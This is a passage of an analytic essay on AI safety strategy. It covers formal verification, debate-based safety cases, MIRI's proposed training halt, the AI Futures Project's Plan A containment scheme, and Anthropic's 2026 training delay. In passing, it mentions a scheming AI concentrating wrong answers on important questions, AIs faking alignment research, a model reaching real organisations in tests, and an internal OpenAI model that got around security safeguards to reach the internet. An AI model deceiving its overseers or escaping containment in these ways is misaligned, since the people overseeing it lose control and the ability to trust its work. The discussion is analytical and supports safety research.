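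*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, tries to make the idea precise. A guaranteed safe system needs a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee has to be quantitative, but it can be a bound on the probability of harm.

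For example, a delivery drone might have to stay at least a kilometre from an airport. The world model could include how the motors respond and assume that the wind never exceeds 60 km/h. The verifier would prove that the drone keeps its distance in any wind up to that speed, whatever command its controller gives. If a storm brought winds of 90 km/h, the proof would still be valid, but the drone might come too close to the airport.

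If $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance of harm according to the model, and $\delta$ is the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, people can conclude only that

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a billion and $\delta$ at 1%, the guarantee is about 1%. A better proof can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

Some properties don't need a model of the outside world. Consider a tiny neural network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output

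$$y = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2).$$

The first term can't exceed 2 and the second can't exceed 1, so $y$ can't exceed 3. This proves the bound for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. The bound is loose, since the true maximum is 2, and such bounds tend to get looser in networks with many layers, but the meaning of the statement is clear. Engineers already prove some useful facts of this kind, such as that a circuit divides numbers correctly.

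Nobody can write "does not harm people" in this form. Surgeons cut people open to help them, and a truthful report can start a bank run. Someone would have to define harm, decide how far into the future to count it, and connect the numbers inside a network to what happens to people outside it.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on this connection. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson argues, software could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. Engineers who verify real systems have known about such limits for decades. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

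Some of these proofs would need a lot of new scientific knowledge. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a safe DNA synthesiser, and says that proving which sequences are harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

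One supporter of provable safety agreed with most of Dickson's points but not with the conclusion. The supporter argued that engineers' past neglect of formal methods is weaker evidence now, because people will soon face much more powerful adversaries and AI will be much better at mathematics. AI has since become much better at mathematics, but Dickson's main objections were about missing science and data, which a better prover does not supply.

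A better reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that the world model doesn't have to be complete and can instead be deliberately pessimistic. A drone's designers could assume winds of 150 km/h, for example. This makes the model less likely to be wrong in a dangerous way, but a drone that has to be safe in any hurricane may never take off. Engineers can often find an acceptable compromise for a narrow machine, but a pessimistic enough model of how people might react to an alignment research AI's papers could prevent it from publishing anything.

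The world models themselves still need a lot of work. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that a world model isn't necessarily safe to use just because its predictions are accurate, since errors can enter at many other points.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work in this area. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) included plans for AI that estimates probabilities with respect to a world model. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, written after what ARIA calls a pivot, describes tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work at unprecedented speed. Such tools could make the software that contains and monitors AI more secure, but they wouldn't protect against its operators' decisions. For example, a perfectly verified sandbox wouldn't have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from reaching real organisations in the UK tests,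 because the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet.

### What cheap proofs do for alignment theory

Theorems can be useful without guaranteeing that a finished AI is safe. In 2025 UK AISI's alignment team said it was looking for asymptotic guarantees, proofs that a training process will produce some property given enough resources, such as good human data and training time. The team thought that experiments on current models might be too weak as evidence, and that full formal verification might be too hard.

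Their main example is debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out a four-part argument that a research AI trained through debate won't sabotage its developers' work: the AI has learned to play the debate game well, good play requires correct answers, the AI will behave similarly once people use it, and being correct most of the time is safe enough. The second part is largely a mathematical question, but the others depend heavily on facts about a particular AI and how people use it, so researchers would also need experiments.

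Even the mathematical part is unfinished, because of a problem that Barnes encountered with human debaters. In the formal version of this problem, a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument that an honest debater would need exponential time to refute. An AI prover might find a proof that some new form of debate avoids this, which would be an advance.

The resulting guarantee would probably be that the AI is right in $1 - \varepsilon$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the AI gives about 1,000 wrong answers in a million. Most of these might do little damage if they were scattered at random, but a scheming AI could save them for the questions that matter most, and the guarantee would still hold.

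Easily obtained proofs would help most with the open problems on UK AISI's list that are already fairly precise, such as whether one new version of debate can work with less accurate probability estimates. The team thought ten times as many theorists could work on existing problems, and many of the problems don't depend on one another, so AI provers could do much of that work. Other problems on the list ask for a definition, for example of honesty, and a prover can't start until somebody has written one. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares this to information theory, which became much easier once people had the concept of entropy.

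One commenter on the team's agenda thought that some ideas might be too big to define before applying them. One example is systematic human error, since a detailed enough model of people would make almost every error look systematic. Researchers might have to let a learning system develop such ideas and find a safe way to use them, which would bring back the problem of trusting the system.

The division of labour Bob described still fits Wentworth and Lorell's experience in 2026, when models helped them with some proofs but hardly ever with new ideas. Bob's estimate of a month's progress may well be too low now, because alignment theory has more precise open problems than it did then. A researcher with a cheap prover can also quickly test a proposed definition by asking for a proof that it has some absurd consequence.

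AI might also learn to write good definitions. Claude's agents wrote thousands of intermediate statements for the Fermat proof, and Axiom's work produced a new result in group theory. In those projects, a bad definition usually made the final theorem harder or impossible to prove, but in alignment it could easily do the opposite. Suppose an AI has to define honesty and then prove that a training method produces it. A weaker definition would make the proof easier. If the AI defined an honest model as one that never asserts anything it believes to be false, a model with no beliefs would count as honest.

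## Whether the plan licenses racing to superintelligence

Anyone who wants AI to solve alignment has to build a capable AI first. Critics say this makes the delegation plan harmful even if it has some chance of working, because companies can use it as a reason to keep building more capable AI. This objection has several versions, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

One version of the objection is that developers have to build the dangerous system in order to make it safe. MIRI's technical governance team argues this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide halt. They doubt that early human-level AI could solve alignment quickly. They think a more capable AI would have a better chance, but building it would carry more risk of catastrophe. They concede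 that the plan "might work" if companies had worked out the details and were much more cautious than the field is today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

Another complaint is that the plan lets developers postpone the hard problem. Scher and colleagues point out that AI companies haven't published detailed plans for automating alignment research. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, calls the companies' plans "nebulous" (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A company that expects AI to fill in the details doesn't have to know them yet, so it can't easily tell whether it is behind schedule. Even Hubinger, who likes the plan, warns against leaving everything to the end.

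The political version is that the plan gives companies and governments a reason not to stop. If AI could soon do decades of alignment research in a year, a government might settle for a short pause, or none. Scher and colleagues treat this as an objection to their own proposal. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related charge against Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He says the company induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself to set a good example. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", so getting rivals to copy them doesn't justify making those rivals hurry. He is criticizing Anthropic's whole strategy, and delegation is only one part of it.

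### If rivals would build it anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, replied in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. American developers could take some extra months for safety at the decisive moment, with automated researchers doing much of the alignment work, if their lead was a year or two but not if it was only a month or two. On this view, delegating alignment research to AI works only if safety-minded developers are ahead.

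A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) used similar reasoning, with numbers, to defend Anthropic. The commenter supposed that things would have about an 80% chance of going right if a careful company developed superintelligence quickly, but only a 60% chance if its rivals did, and concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet for the careful company.

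This leaves out the possibility that the careful company loses the race anyway. If it has a 30% chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome when it stays in is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.66,$$

compared with 0.60 if it drops out. Staying in therefore gains six percentage points. But another strong competitor probably makes everyone hurry, and if that lowers everybody's chances by more than six points, the careful company should have stopped. The commenter's argument could survive this, but it needs an estimate of how much the company speeds up the race.

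The rivals' progress also depends partly on the leaders. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This would help only for a while. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

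Many people inside the companies seem to feel trapped by this. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Supporters included John Schulman, who helped write OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, and Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led the Superalignment team. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, but Schulman's and Sutskever's support shows that people can favour delegating alignment research to AI without wanting a race.

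### What MIRI's halt would forbid and allow

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan relies on enhanced human researchers, who would probably take decades to arrive, so it requires halting the race to superintelligence first. Delegating alignment research to AI could continue during a race, at least in principle, since each new model might be a better alignment researcher. Governments have less reason to agree to a halt if they expect AI to solve alignment soon.

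Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would eventually include nearly every country. The coalition would limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and would locate and monitor the chips that perform them. The proposed thresholds are first guesses that negotiators could change.

| Activity | Under MIRI's proposed agreement |
|---|---|
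| Training with more than $10^{24}$ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Training with fewer than $10^{22}$ operations | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards more capable general AI, or that would undermine monitoring | Forbidden |
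| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Building safe AI for one application, such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, four times the maximum. The chip rule makes cheating slow. An H100 does roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would reach $10^{22}$ operations in two weeks but would take about four years to reach $10^{24}$.

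The research ban is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues say they don't like it either. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After five years of this, a model that now takes $10^{24}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^5} \approx 4 \times 10^{21},$$

and anyone could train it without approval. A limit on computing alone would therefore stop working within a few years.

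Researchers could keep most of their current AI tools. They could run existing coding agents and train small models, unless the research ban covered their methods. In Anthropic's August experiments, for example, each attempt to repair a small model took about half an hour on one chip. On an H100, that is about $10^{18}$ operations, a ten-thousandth of the amount that would require approval.

The halt would prevent anyone from building the AI that the delegation plan calls for, because MIRI wants development to stop before AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that if such a system already existed, governments would need more invasive measures, because they would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new ones. If Anthropic's models have since passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, as METR thinks plausible,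 an agreement signed now might have to restrict some tools that the original proposal would have left unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project would develop it. The halt could last for decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

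It isn't obvious how alignment researchers would meet these conditions if they could study only weak models. Yudkowsky himself thinks success on weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. Better theory and smarter people to judge it would help, but somebody would still have to decide when the theory was good enough. MIRI's plan gives humanity more time to work on this problem but doesn't solve it.

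The drawbacks would also be serious. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would lose some useful AI, that governments could abuse the monitoring, and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

### Delegation without the race

In *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the AI Futures Project tries to combine a slowdown with delegation. It presents the scenario's "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

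Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries find about 98.5% of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and track new chips from the factory. They then let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human geniuses. Billions of these AIs work on alignment, while others cure diseases and do most office jobs.

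The AIs may not be fully aligned, so the plan relies mainly on containing them. Their data centres have such slow connections to the outside that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and people monitor their written reasoning. The first goal is to get enough useful work from them to build AIs that won't fake alignment research. Those AIs can then do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. People give AI control over things like nuclear weapons only when they are very sure of the result, perhaps around 2040, and superintelligence comes later.

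Plan A applies the delegation plan on an enormous scale, without a race. It answers the political version of the charge well, because it shows that people can accept AI help without opposing a slowdown. But it doesn't answer people who object to building the dangerous system at all. Yudkowsky doubts that people can safely read what a much smarter AI writes, and Plan A would have them read the work of billions of genius-level AIs. The plan's defenders would reply that these AIs are no smarter than the smartest people, and that other AIs would help guard them.

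Alexander's main worry about waiting longer to build them is that the agreement would collapse, as arms-control treaties often have. A country might also use its hidden 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training runs would become easier to hide.

The AI Futures Project includes a longer halt as "Plan S", a name Lifland links to MIRI's agreement. In the discussion of the scenario, one of its authors said Plan S might even be better than Plan A. A commenter thought human enhancement was the obvious use for the extra time. The author doubted that the whole population could become much smarter even within 60 years, and worried that enhanced people might "just race as fast as possible" to superintelligence. So people who agree that development should slow down still disagree about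 who should do the research in the meantime.

Plan A could also make a later race worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that the two countries would be pausing software progress while building up computing power. If the agreement failed, AI could improve much faster than it would have without the plan. One commenter on the scenario preferred to restrict computing power and let algorithms improve slowly. Another wanted to stop researchers from sharing their discoveries, because an efficient enough algorithm might not need a giant data centre. One of Plan A's authors replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

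### Anthropic in November 2026

Critics can point to the conduct of companies with a delegation plan, as well as to scenarios. On 18 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the coalition accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all want the halt MIRI calls for. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, also in November, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

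Anthropic's chief executive defended its strategy on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that Anthropic can lower it across the industry through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

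Amodei opposes stopping because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he now thinks the industry has to slow down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make the model harder to steal. He says no incident prompted this. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters.

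Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days.

Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is still doing research during the delay and can presumably use what it learns in the delayed run. A 14-day wait after every model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

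Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their result isn't an independent check. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

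These figures are a little unfair to Anthropic, since the training delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of good security work could be valuable even if dangerous AI arrived on almost the same date. The waiting period could also help the delegation plan, because it restricts only capabilities research, so Anthropic could put a new model to work on alignment first. If the model thinks ten times as fast as a person, 14 days gives it about 140 days of human thinking time, and 90 days gives it about two and a half years. That head start is useful, but not large if alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks.

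One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and would have used the time for other work anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't easily tell, but the staff transfers would be expensive if the pause were only for show.

The delay also shows that competition doesn't force companies to always go at full speed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. If both leading companies can delay training for some weeks, "rivals would build it anyway" is a weaker excuse for refusing to do so, though it remains a serious reason not to stop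 alone for years.

### Blame and cause

Critics sometimes conflate the charge that racing is wrong with the charge that the delegation plan causes racing. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25%. Scher and colleagues consider even 10% unacceptable, and point out that other industries guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who agrees may think it wrong to impose such a risk on people who never consented, even if a rival would otherwise impose the same one. A gun dealer is still to blame for a sale even if the customer could have bought the gun next door. Amodei's defence is that Anthropic reduces the overall risk, which would be a good moral reason if it were true.

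Testing the charge that the plan causes racing requires a comparison with a world in which nobody believes in automated alignment research. Companies might race just as hard there. Scher and colleagues mention that Elon Musk has said he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. That reason doesn't depend on AI solving alignment, and neither do money or rivalry with China. But Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. If the delegation plan is a large part of why it believes this, the plan helps keep one of the leading companies in the race.

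One sign that the plan speeds up development would be records of executives or officials rejecting a longer pause because they expected AI to solve alignment. Recruitment could be another, since Amodei says many people joined Anthropic for its responsible practices. Anthropic's reputation for safety has brought more talent into the race if those people would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, but has mostly moved talent between companies if they would have gone to OpenAI. Researchers could also measure how often work by automated alignment researchers makes models more capable.

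Companies could also say in advance what would make them stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something like this: common limits on how well models may predict text until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover say they think this would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could game the measure. The milestone would at least give critics a way to test their claim that the plan causes a race. If a company missed it and kept going because it expected its next model to help it catch up, that would be a clear case.
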